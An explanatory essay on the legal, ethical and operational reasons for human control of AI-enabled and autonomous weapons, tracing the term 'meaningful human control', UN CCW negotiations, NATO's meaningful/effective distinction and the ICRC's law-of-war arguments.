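# Meaningful and effective human control of AI-enabled weapons: the legal, ethical and operational reasons for human involvement

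## AI-enabled weapons and the debate over human control

AI-enabled weapons include those that select and attack targets on their own and those whose use depends on software that sifts data or recommends what to strike. Armed forces already use both. Governments broadly accept that people should keep some control over these weapons, but diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have disagreed since 2013 about what that control should involve. Some want a person to approve each strike, while others think firm limits set before the weapon is switched on can be enough.

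### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, has long pressed for rules on such weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a stored description of, say, a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not need AI to do this. A landmine meets the definition because a footstep sets it off and the person who laid it cannot know whose footstep it will be. A weapon is not autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or stay locked on to a target that a person has already picked.

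Many warships carry the Phalanx gun to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar finds the missile, and the gun tracks it and opens fire within seconds, while a crew member watches and can halt it. Most current uses of autonomous weapons are similar. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always under live supervision. The ICRC worries that armed forces are relaxing these customary limits.

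An AI decision-support system analyses data or proposes targets or plans, but formally leaves the decision to use force with a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a system made by the American company Palantir that pools data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models identify vehicles and structures and track them over time, and language models search text for signs of where hostile forces are and what they intend. By Palantir's account, users can also set conditions that trigger an alert and question the system in plain English. Other decision-support systems also propose targets.

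The two technologies put human control in doubt in different ways. With an autonomous weapon, the user (anyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack) does not choose the specific target, and may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The user makes an earlier, more general decision to activate a particular weapon in a particular place for a certain time. With decision support, a person formally decides on each strike but may exercise little judgment, as when an officer approves every recommendation. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which the way a system presents the options influences the choice, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

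### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the attack, as with Britain's Reaper drones, whose flight crew must command every weapon release. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon fires by itself but someone supervises and can stop it. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, cite the automatic modes in air and missile defences, which many countries use because simultaneous threats could overwhelm a human crew. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after activation, as with a mine.

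These labels describe a person's place in the process but not what the person can do. *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, describes a hypothetical person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but controls almost nothing. This is nominal human control, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens.

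The labels can also make control look weaker than it is, because people can exercise much of it before they switch the weapon on. They can restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of times the weapon may fire. A gun that shoots at anything fast and inbound can do only a few things if it runs for twenty minutes in an empty stretch of ocean, but it can do many, some of them terrible, if it runs for a week beside an airport. The hardware and the operator's place in the loop are the same in both cases. The ICRC concludes from this that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, and that they can do so only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

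### Three rules of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they may attack. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the debate.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at the military side of each pair.
- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
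- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

The ICRC holds that all three rules depend on human judgement about the particular context, and that people remain answerable for that judgement. The need for judgement is plainest in proportionality, because there is no common unit for weighing expected deaths against military advantage, and lawyers and governments disagree about what to count on each side.

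### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, grew out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011 did not fit this promise well. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war.

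Article 36, which takes its name from a treaty article requiring states to review the legality of new weapons, compared the two statements in April 2013. It argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a promise of human control alone commits a government to very little, because nobody foresees a weapon operating without a human having set some of its parameters. It therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three requirements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that an individual attack might cover several objects, but held that control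 is no longer meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration.

Article 36 left much else open, apparently on purpose. Heather Roff, a researcher, later developed the idea with the group's head, Richard Moyes. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), Roff writes that Moyes coined the phrase and privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Article 36 (2016) similarly described the phrase in public as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. That same year, Moyes and Roff reduced the case to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without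 understanding the situation, does not supply that control in any real sense. They added that the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that the concept still needed defining.

The phrase travelled quickly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, launched in London in the same month as Article 36's paper. By November 2013 Human Rights Watch (2013) was telling diplomats in Geneva that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". The diplomats were there for a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties and takes decisions by consensus, a rule that, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, kept them from opening treaty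 negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The convention's first expert meeting on the subject took place in May 2014, and by then, according to the legal scholar Masoud Zamani in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the phrase had become a major term of art. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the convention's name for its topic.)

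Campaigners and diplomats had been using the phrase "meaningful human control" for five years when the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of it in 2018. Academic writing often credits them with the phrase, but they contributed a theory of what makes control meaningful.

### Rival wordings

Governments disagree over the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate" to "meaningful" and "judgment" to "control". It has argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and that no single level of human judgment suits every context, since computers perform some functions better than people do. "Appropriate" allows for cases in which the right amount of human involvement at the moment of firing is none. "Sufficient", which is also used, suggests a minimum that every weapon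 must reach. By late 2017, according to the campaigners' newsletter CCW Report (2017), dozens of states favoured "meaningful or appropriate or adequate" human control, wording broad enough for nearly every government to accept.

The CCW's group of governmental experts, which drafted possible elements of an agreement from 2024 to 2026, settled for a time on the adjective "context-appropriate" but kept changing the nouns it described. The July 2024 draft, which Article 36 (2024) quoted in its comments, used "human involvement and judgement". "Involvement" is the weakest of the nouns, since a person can be involved without being able to alter anything. By early 2025, as a briefing note by Article 36 (2025) shows, the draft had changed to "human control and judgement", and the December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), reversed the order to "human judgement and control". To achieve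 this, the December version said, states should limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements, ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time.

At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why the wording mattered to delegates. Israel had objected to the earlier phrase because it suggests continuous human control while the weapon operates; it wanted room for judgement exercised through design, operating limits and mission planning. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the wider set of controls that lawful use may require, and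 that the essential thing is human judgement in applying the law. Panama and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, as could Greece, which read the text as making clear that humans exercise the control.

Singapore objected to a related proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said no human could intervene meaningfully against an air attack that arrives within seconds. In the ICRC's view, existing law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which need not mean direct control over the weapon itself.

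Part of this dispute seems to be only about wording. Roff argued in 2016 that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" are equivalent, because both place the legal duties on people and neither requires physical control of a weapon after its release. The argument seems right on those two points, and Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), was also prepared to accept either "meaningful human control" or the longer UN formula. But the governments were also bargaining over a substantive question, whether any future rule would require them to keep someone watching, and able to step in, after a weapon is activated.

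They were less explicit about the purpose of human involvement. Human Rights Watch told the 2013 meeting that it would be inherently wrong for robotic weapons to make life-and-death decisions. Panama wanted human control partly so that someone could be held legally responsible for a violation. The British delegate spoke of the control that states exercise over their forces to achieve "military and strategic effect", a concern that any commander would have even in a war fought far from civilians. In such statements, "human control" covers every kind of control, whatever its purpose. A NATO research team later separated the legal and ethical aims from the operational one and gave each its own name.

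If trials showed that a drone made fewer mistakes identifying armoured vehicles when its operator could not intervene, someone who had wanted the operator there for accuracy would have a reason to remove the operator. A lawyer would ask whether limits set beforehand could satisfy the three rules of attack. The result would not change the view of someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill.

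## What separates meaningful from effective human control

In 2019, British defence researchers Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher proposed calling human control "meaningful" when people want it for legal or ethical reasons, and "effective" when they want it because it helps a military operation succeed. Many later writers use the words differently, and Boardman and Butcher did not apply the distinction consistently in their own paper.

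*An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019) came from an exploratory team, a small group that NATO's Science and Technology Organization sets up to judge whether a subject deserves a longer study. Jurriaan van Diggelen's *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (2019) lists NASA, the US Air Force's research laboratory, and institutes from Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden among the participants. The team looked at AI-based military systems in general, not only weapons. Boardman and McNeish returned to the subject in 2024 in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which misdates the team's paper to 2017.

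### The two terms

Boardman and Butcher used "appropriate human control" for the whole mix of control that a system needs in a given situation, and divided it into two parts. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reproduce their diagram and describe the parts in roughly these terms:

- **Meaningful human control** has a legal element and an ethical one. The legal element is compliance with international humanitarian law and accountability for military operations. The ethical element is a moral foundation for military decisions and actions.
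- **Effective human control** is human involvement in decisions that improves performance, reduces risk and prevents undesirable outcomes.

The case for effective control rests on the assumption that people and machines working towards a shared goal do better together than either does alone, but the legal and ethical elements do not depend on it.

A naval scenario in Van Diggelen's slides shows how the purposes of meaningful and effective control differ. A warship notices small boats heading towards it, some probably fishing boats and others probably fast attack craft. A naval helicopter and a probable drone are also nearby. The crew has little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to deceive them. A legal adviser would want an officer to check the boats before the ship fires, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets. The captain would also want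 that officer to keep the ship from shooting down a friendly helicopter or wasting its last missiles on a decoy, although neither would break the rule of distinction, which protects civilians.

### A description that names no motive

The NATO researchers' working description of human control requires that people "have the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time" and that, through those choices, they can influence AI-based systems to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later.

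None of this specifies who wants the effect or why. On the warship, the wanted effect might be sinking an attack craft, and the unwanted ones might include killing fishermen, hitting the helicopter and running out of missiles. An officer who has good information, enough time and the power to stop the weapon can guard against all of these. The team's six dimensions of control, which include time and understanding of the system, also leave out what the officer is trying to achieve.

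The description does not specify a purpose, so we cannot use it to determine how much information is enough. Suppose the officer knows exactly where the helicopter is and how many missiles remain, but nobody has mentioned that the ship is crossing a fishing ground. The officer then knows enough for the captain's purposes but not for the lawyer's.

Several writers have nevertheless used the sentence to define *meaningful* control. Van Diggelen put it on a slide in October 2019 as the answer to "What is meaningful human control?", and Liu and Xu treat it the same way. All three were using "meaningful" broadly, to mean all human control worth having. Boardman and McNeish present the sentence as a description of human control in general, which fits its wording better. They credit it to HFM-330, the NATO task group that continued the exploratory team's work, although van Diggelen's slide shows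 the wording was in use by 2019.

The description leaves out one motive for human control, the belief that a machine should never decide to kill. It covers effects on the environment, and this belief is not about effects. A commander could set limits in good time and on good information, then let the weapon choose among the soldiers within them. This would fit the description, even though the machine would still be deciding whom to kill.

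### A slip in the abstract, and a later repair

The abstract of the 2019 paper uses "meaningful" where the body of the paper would use "effective". It defines meaningful human control as the ability to make a timely and informed choice about how to influence an AI-based system to get "the best possible operational outcomes". In the body, operational performance is the purpose of effective control, while meaningful control concerns law and ethics.

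The duty to spare civilians applies even when sparing them brings no military benefit. One could defend the abstract by saying that an unlawful outcome is never the best possible one. Commanders have reason to think this way, and the operational case for control often includes compliance with the law, but this defence treats lawfulness as part of operational success rather than as a separate duty.

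Boardman and McNeish handled the formula better in 2024. They quoted it as a description of human control in general and presented meaningful and effective control as "two interrelated motivations" behind it. This treats both terms as the same kind of thing, a reason for wanting a person involved. It only partly fixes the problem, because "operational outcomes" still favours one of the two motivations. The working description, which they quote later in the same paper, avoids that bias and is the better choice for a general account.

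### Law and ethics as separate reasons

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives three reasons for human control: legal compliance, ethical acceptability, and safety together with military efficiency. The third covers roughly what Boardman and Butcher called effective control, including the protection of friendly forces and the success of the operation. Unlike Boardman and Butcher, the study treats law and ethics as separate reasons. Boardman and McNeish cite the study alongside their own two reasons, and describe much of the debate as being about legal, ethical and operational concerns.

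The distinction between meaningful and effective control matters when a weapon is lawful but ethically objectionable. If an autonomous gun could reliably tell soldiers who are fighting from those who have surrendered or been wounded, and a commander used it only where there were no civilians, its use might be lawful. Boulanin and colleagues would still see an ethical problem, because the gun treats people as data points and removes the chance for a soldier to show mercy that the law does not require. They conclude that ethics may call for limits beyond those of the law, especially for weapons aimed at people.

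Merging law and ethics can also hide a disagreement about what meaningful control adds to existing law. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing law of war. The other, which the primer calls maximalist, treats it as a further requirement, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing rule should still be illegal without it. Members of both schools could say they want control "for legal and ethical reasons" but disagree about whether the same weapon should be legal.

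Legal duties and ethical commitments also differ in whom they bind. The law of war applies to both sides in a conflict. Boardman and McNeish write of the "ethical commitments of the organisations and States" that develop and use AI systems, and a government can usually tighten or relax its own commitments without its enemy's agreement. An official who knows only that a feature is for "meaningful control" cannot tell whether removing it would break the law or an ethical commitment.

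Boulanin and colleagues distinguish ethical concern about results, chiefly the risk to civilians, from ethical concern about how people reach the decision to use force. Someone concerned about results should want less human intervention if good evidence shows that intervention gets more civilians killed. That person reasons much as a commander does about performance, but with a focus on civilian lives. Boardman and Butcher's scheme nevertheless places this concern under the ethical element of meaningful control, together with the objection to a machine making the decision at all.

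There is still a case for grouping law and ethics. The law of war grew partly out of ethical objections to particular weapons, and it still refers to ethical considerations. The Martens Clause, which first appeared in a treaty of 1899, provides that where no treaty rule applies, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The rules on attacks also overlap with both sorts of ethical concern, since they aim to reduce harm and require people to take an active part in applying them.

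Boulanin and colleagues' guidance supports the grouping, perhaps unintentionally. They set two requirements for anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects, which matters for legal, ethical and operational reasons. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in the use of force, and here they cite only legal compliance, moral responsibility and accountability. A commander interested only in results could give up that judgement if a machine produced the right results without it, but on this account law and ethics would still require it.

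They also write that users must "balance" the three objectives. The word suits legal compliance poorly, because a commander may not accept even a slightly unlawful attack in exchange for a much more efficient one. A two-way division between meaningful and effective control at least keeps the law separate from performance. It works well enough if the legal and ethical elements stay explicit within "meaningful", as they do in the 2019 diagram.

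### Other meanings of "effective control"

Horowitz and Scharre made "effective control" a *part* of meaningful control. On their account, meaningful control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have prepared the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

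The third component concerns safety. A weapon that is lawful when it functions properly could still do great harm if it malfunctions or meets a situation that nobody expected. A pilot who fires a missile that cannot be recalled still has effective control in this sense, provided the pilot understands how the missile will behave and where its limits lie. Boardman and Butcher would put most of this under the reduction of risk, outside meaningful control. Meaningful control therefore includes effective control as Horowitz and Scharre use the terms, but not as Boardman and Butcher use them.

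"Effective" often means only that something works. Boulanin and colleagues use it this way when they discuss how hard it is for a supervisor to exercise "effective human control" over a fast-moving system. They mean control that makes a real difference, whatever the reason for wanting it. Diplomats also sometimes use "effective" as an alternative to "meaningful". Article 36 said early on that "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" could all refer to the same or a similar idea, and negotiators who choose an adjective to keep talks going are unlikely to intend a technical distinction.

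In international law, "effective control" is an established test of when a state is responsible for what other people do. Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the rebels' abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Paying, arming and training the rebels and helping to select their targets were not enough. Criminal courts use the same term for a commander's real ability to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Both tests concern power over other people, not whether a human operator improves a machine's performance. A lawyer who reads Boardman and Butcher without knowing their definitions could easily take "effective control", rather than "meaningful control", to be their legal term.

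Liu and Xu cite Boardman and Butcher but relate the two terms differently. They take meaningful control to be strategic guidance at the "macro" level and effective control to be operational execution at the "micro" level, where engineers and users put the guidance into practice. This reading is understandable, since the ethical element of the 2019 scheme is a foundation for decisions and effective control enables performance. But it treats a difference in purpose as a difference in level. Legal duties often fall on the person at the console, who must stop an attack if they learn that the target is a school, and operational aims can be strategic, such as winning control of the air.

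The reading also implies that effective control is only a means of achieving meaningful control. But Liu and Xu depart from this view when they repeat Boardman and Butcher's warning that a narrow focus on performance can erode meaningful control. That warning would make little sense if performance were only the means of carrying out the legal and ethical guidance.

NATO's researchers have not settled on the narrow sense of "meaningful" either. The NATO STO group HFM-330 published its final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group treats meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people, organisations and technology. It offers 17 possible methods of securing control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness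 and organisational training. A navy that wanted only to avoid sinking its own ships would want many of these methods too, so "meaningful" here seems to cover control in general.

### One ability, wanted for different reasons

In the texts, meaningful and effective human control appear to be a single ability that people want for different reasons, rather than two kinds of control that an engineer might install separately. Boardman and McNeish call the two "motivations" and give both the same working description and the same six dimensions. One table lists these as "dimensions of human control" and another as "dimensions of meaningful human control", but the six are the same. Their sample design requirements include letting a trained person limit where, when and how a system may act, which would be useful to both a lawyer and a tactician.

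The same overlap appears in discussions of the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite these incidents in discussing the "accountability gap", the danger that a weapon hits the wrong target and no human is held responsible, because the controller did not choose that target. Boulanin and colleagues draw an operational lesson from the same incidents about crews who must suddenly take charge after long hours with nothing to do. Both the legal or moral concern and the military one are about the same crews losing control of the weapon.

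A person who is in charge only on paper cannot carry out a legal duty, make a real moral decision or catch the machine's mistakes. Without the ability to exercise control, human involvement fails to serve its legal, ethical and operational purposes all at once, which also suggests that meaningful and effective control are not separate things.

Meaningful and effective control can conflict, which is the best argument for treating them as two kinds of control, but two reasons for a single kind of control can also conflict. Boardman and Butcher warned that demanding too much input from users can cause delays, biases and mistakes, so control that somebody wants for legal or ethical reasons can make a system perform worse. Similarly, a hospital may have a second nurse check every dose because the rules require it and because the check catches errors. If the checks start to delay urgent treatment,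 these reasons conflict over how much checking there should be, who should do it and when, even though both are reasons for the same check.

Each reason for human control also sets its own standard for whether the control is good enough. Boardman and McNeish discuss cases in which nobody can supervise a weapon in real time, for example because the enemy is jamming communications or incoming missiles leave no time to react. People must then exercise control in advance by setting limits. To count as *meaningful*, Boardman and McNeish say, this control has to take account of the moral, ethical and legal situations that might arise.

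A warship's captain might allow its guns to fire automatically for ten minutes in one direction, after making sure that the ship's helicopter will stay out of the way. If the guns work properly, this may be excellent effective control. It is still poor meaningful control if the captain never asked whether fishing boats would cross the same stretch of water. The law required the captain to ask this, even though the helicopter's safety did not depend on it, and the ship needed no extra equipment to meet that requirement.

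## Legal reasons: what the law of war asks of people

Apart from the rules on mines, the treaties on the law of war do not mention autonomous weapons. Lawyers who think the law requires human control infer this from general rules about attacks. Governments wrote down many of these rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but some, including the United States and Turkey, have not. The ICRC regards the main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

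### The argument step by step

The ICRC makes the case in its position paper on autonomous weapons, which it first published in October 2025. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law's duties fall on people, not on machines.
2. These duties call for judgements about values and about the circumstances of a particular attack.
3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.
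4. That person must therefore judge in advance whether the strikes the weapon might make would be lawful.
5. Nobody can judge this without limiting the weapon and its surroundings enough to be reasonably certain of the effects.

Few governments dispute that duties under the law of war fall on people. States and armed groups can act only through human beings, and Additional Protocol I addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the person who bears a duty need not do all the work involved. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, and insists only that a person decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

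The need for judgement is clearest in hard cases. The ICRC imagines a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. The theft could look the same from outside whatever the thief's motive, but whether soldiers may attack depends on that motive. A thief who wants to sell the weapons is still legally protected from attack. Stealing them to help the other side counts as taking a direct part in the fighting, so soldiers may attack the thief for as long as the theft lasts.

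By definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. This uncertainty is partly a matter of degree, since a commander who fires an ordinary missile at a building does not know who will be walking past when it lands. But that commander has chosen the building, and can ask what it is for and who is likely to be near it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to ask these questions about everything in the area that might trigger a strike.

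The last two steps depend on how much certainty the law requires. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Read literally, that standard is one no weapon could meet, because shells go astray and missiles malfunction. Elsewhere the ICRC asks users only to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, and Boulanin and colleagues require "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. This weaker standard fits the existing rules better, because they refer to the harm an attacker expects and the precautions that are feasible.

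Boulanin and colleagues group the available limits into three types. Users can restrict the weapon itself, including its targets, its operating time and the area it covers. They can control the environment, for example by fencing civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. The study recommends combining all three, but the combination can vary by situation, since tight limits on time and place can make up for lighter supervision.

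### Numbers, context and predictability

According to SIPRI and the ICRC, reasonable certainty is hard to achieve because the weapons process numerical data, circumstances change, and some systems behave unpredictably.

An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, but those readings often can't reliably show whether a legal category applies. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements might produce similar sensor readings. Even a weapon that recognised every white flag would need a person to decide what the flag meant in that place, because France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

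A correct judgement about an attack can become wrong when the context changes. A wounded soldier may stop being a lawful target within seconds. The number of civilians near a target can change by the hour, as can the military value of destroying it. The longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the more likely something important will change after the user's last check.

The ICRC is most worried about weapons whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain, and about machine-learning systems that go on changing after activation. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". If nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military target, or limit its effects, in any of its normal uses, the law bans the weapon altogether as indiscriminate by nature. If the problem arises only in some circumstances, the law bans attacks with the weapon in those.

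The ICRC goes further with complex swarms, groups of weapons whose interactions can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. Users could predict such behaviour only as probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This conclusion seems too quick, because gunners also rely on probabilities. They know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where each will land. A swarm whose behaviour varied only within narrow, well-tested bounds might be more predictable than artillery. The stronger objection to these swarms is that test results hold only for the conditions the testers anticipated, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones, for example by feeding false signals to the sensors.

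### A warship and a bridge

Whether an object is a lawful target can depend heavily on context, as the ICRC's distinction between kinds of target shows. To be a lawful target, or "military objective", an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use. A warship is military by nature, while a bridge is normally civilian but can become a military objective if, for example, enemy troops are about to cross it.

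Suppose a commander expects an armoured column to cross a river that morning but does not know which of four bridges it will use. The commander activates a weapon that will circle for six hours and attack bridges along that stretch. An hour later, the column turns back. None of the bridges is now a military objective, and destroying one would cut off civilians for no military gain. The bridges look the same, so they still match the target profile. Their legal status changed because the enemy decided to turn back, which the weapon's cameras cannot detect. The plan was doubtful from the start, because the column was never going to use all four bridges and the profile did not distinguish between them.

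Now suppose the commander sends a similar weapon over open sea to look for a particular class of enemy warship. If one changes course and heads for home, it is still a warship. Its shape and radar signature are also some evidence of its legal status, because few civilian vessels resemble it. The ICRC similarly says that a submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel make it less likely that a merchant ship will trigger the weapon. By contrast, a weapon that looks for ordinary trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily strike the same sort of truck carrying civilians trying to escape.

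A warship is a comparatively safe choice of target because its status is fairly stable. But its crew may surrender, or fishing boats may drift close enough to make an attack disproportionate, so the commander still needs to limit the time and area in which the weapon operates.

From this contrast, the ICRC concludes that a new treaty should allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal status can change quickly. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of such weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

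The bridge example does not quite show that existing law forbids every use of autonomous weapons against such targets. Someone who was watching the column and could stop the weapon instantly might still comply with the law. The ICRC does not rule this out, since it calls compliance "difficult, if not impossible". A treaty could reasonably ban a practice that armies would seldom carry out lawfully, but the ban would be a new rule.

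### When an attack begins

Many duties in Additional Protocol I apply to "attacks", which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary. With a rifle, the decision to attack and the violence are almost simultaneous. An autonomous weapon may wait hours after activation before its first strike, and lawyers disagree about when the attack begins.

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, the last point at which it needs a person. Under this view, the commander must verify the targets and weigh the expected civilian harm before switching the weapon on. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack also applies while the weapon waits for a target, which is one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting weapons that people can monitor and deactivate. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a target, the legal duties would seem to arise when no person was making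 a decision. A commander might then claim that there was no attack to assess at activation, and that by the time there was one, the weapon had already fired.

The ICRC finds support in the law on mines. Under a 1996 protocol to the CCW, several rules that usually govern attacks already apply when soldiers lay a mine, before anybody steps on it.

The ICRC's main argument is less secure. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, so the attack must begin at activation. Someone who doubts that a person must assess each attack could reject that conclusion. The ICRC also treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. This has the odd consequence that if nothing ever triggers the weapon, there was apparently no attack, so the commander cannot know at activation whether one has begun.

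These problems may matter less than they appear to. Some of the duties apply to people who plan an attack, and planning comes before the attack, whenever the attack is said to begin. A commander who sends out a weapon expecting it to strike something is surely planning an attack. The starting point matters more to someone who wants to read the rules narrowly, and the ICRC's answer would rule out that reading.

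A related dispute is over what counts as one attack. Suppose a weapon makes twenty strikes. Nineteen destroy valuable radars far from any civilians, but the twentieth hits an obsolete radar beside an apartment block and kills residents. The twentieth strike is probably unlawful if it is a separate attack, but if all twenty count as one attack, their total military advantage might seem to outweigh the deaths. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack, but allows a commander to consider its contribution to a larger operation when the strikes are closely related, as when several are meant to disable a single air-defence system. The larger operation must still have defined limits, because otherwise a commander could justify almost any strike by its contribution to the war as a whole.

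### Fixed limits or better machines

People who accept the same rules can disagree about whether technical progress will reduce the need for human control. One school holds that the law limits autonomy whatever the technology, because people must make the legal judgements. The ICRC largely takes this position and says that users cannot delegate these judgements to machines. Another school judges weapons by whether their attacks comply with the rules, so a sufficiently reliable weapon could need less human control.

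Russia has made arguments of the second kind. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But Russia also called human control important for compliance with the law. It wants each state to choose the form of control, which could mean quite strict control or very little.

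The rule on precautions provides the best argument against fixed limits. It requires attackers to take feasible steps to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. The ICRC argues that this may oblige a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, even if a faster autonomous one is available. But the rule can also favour the autonomous weapon. If realistic trials showed that an autonomous missile hit half as many civilian vehicles as one guided by a pilot, a commander who chose the piloted missile would need a better reason for accepting the extra deaths than a general preference for human decisions.

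A supporter of fixed limits could answer that the commander would still make the legal judgement, using the trial results, and would still have to restrict the missile to conditions like those of the trials. This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it concedes that the weapon's performance affects how much human control the law requires.

The objection to relying on better technology cannot rest only on the information that sensors miss. Better image recognition would have identified the bridges more accurately, but it would not have revealed that the column had turned back. Engineers might, however, connect the weapon to surveillance aircraft and intercepted radio messages, and it could then receive that information before its commander did.

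Proportionality presents a deeper problem. Engineers can test whether software recognises tanks because they know which objects are tanks, but they have no comparable list of correct answers about how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military advantage. They could train the software to match the decisions of experienced officers, but officers disagree, and matching their average decision would not show that the software's decision was lawful. Someone with legal responsibility would still have to decide which trade-offs were acceptable, though they could do so in advance for a narrow set of circumstances.

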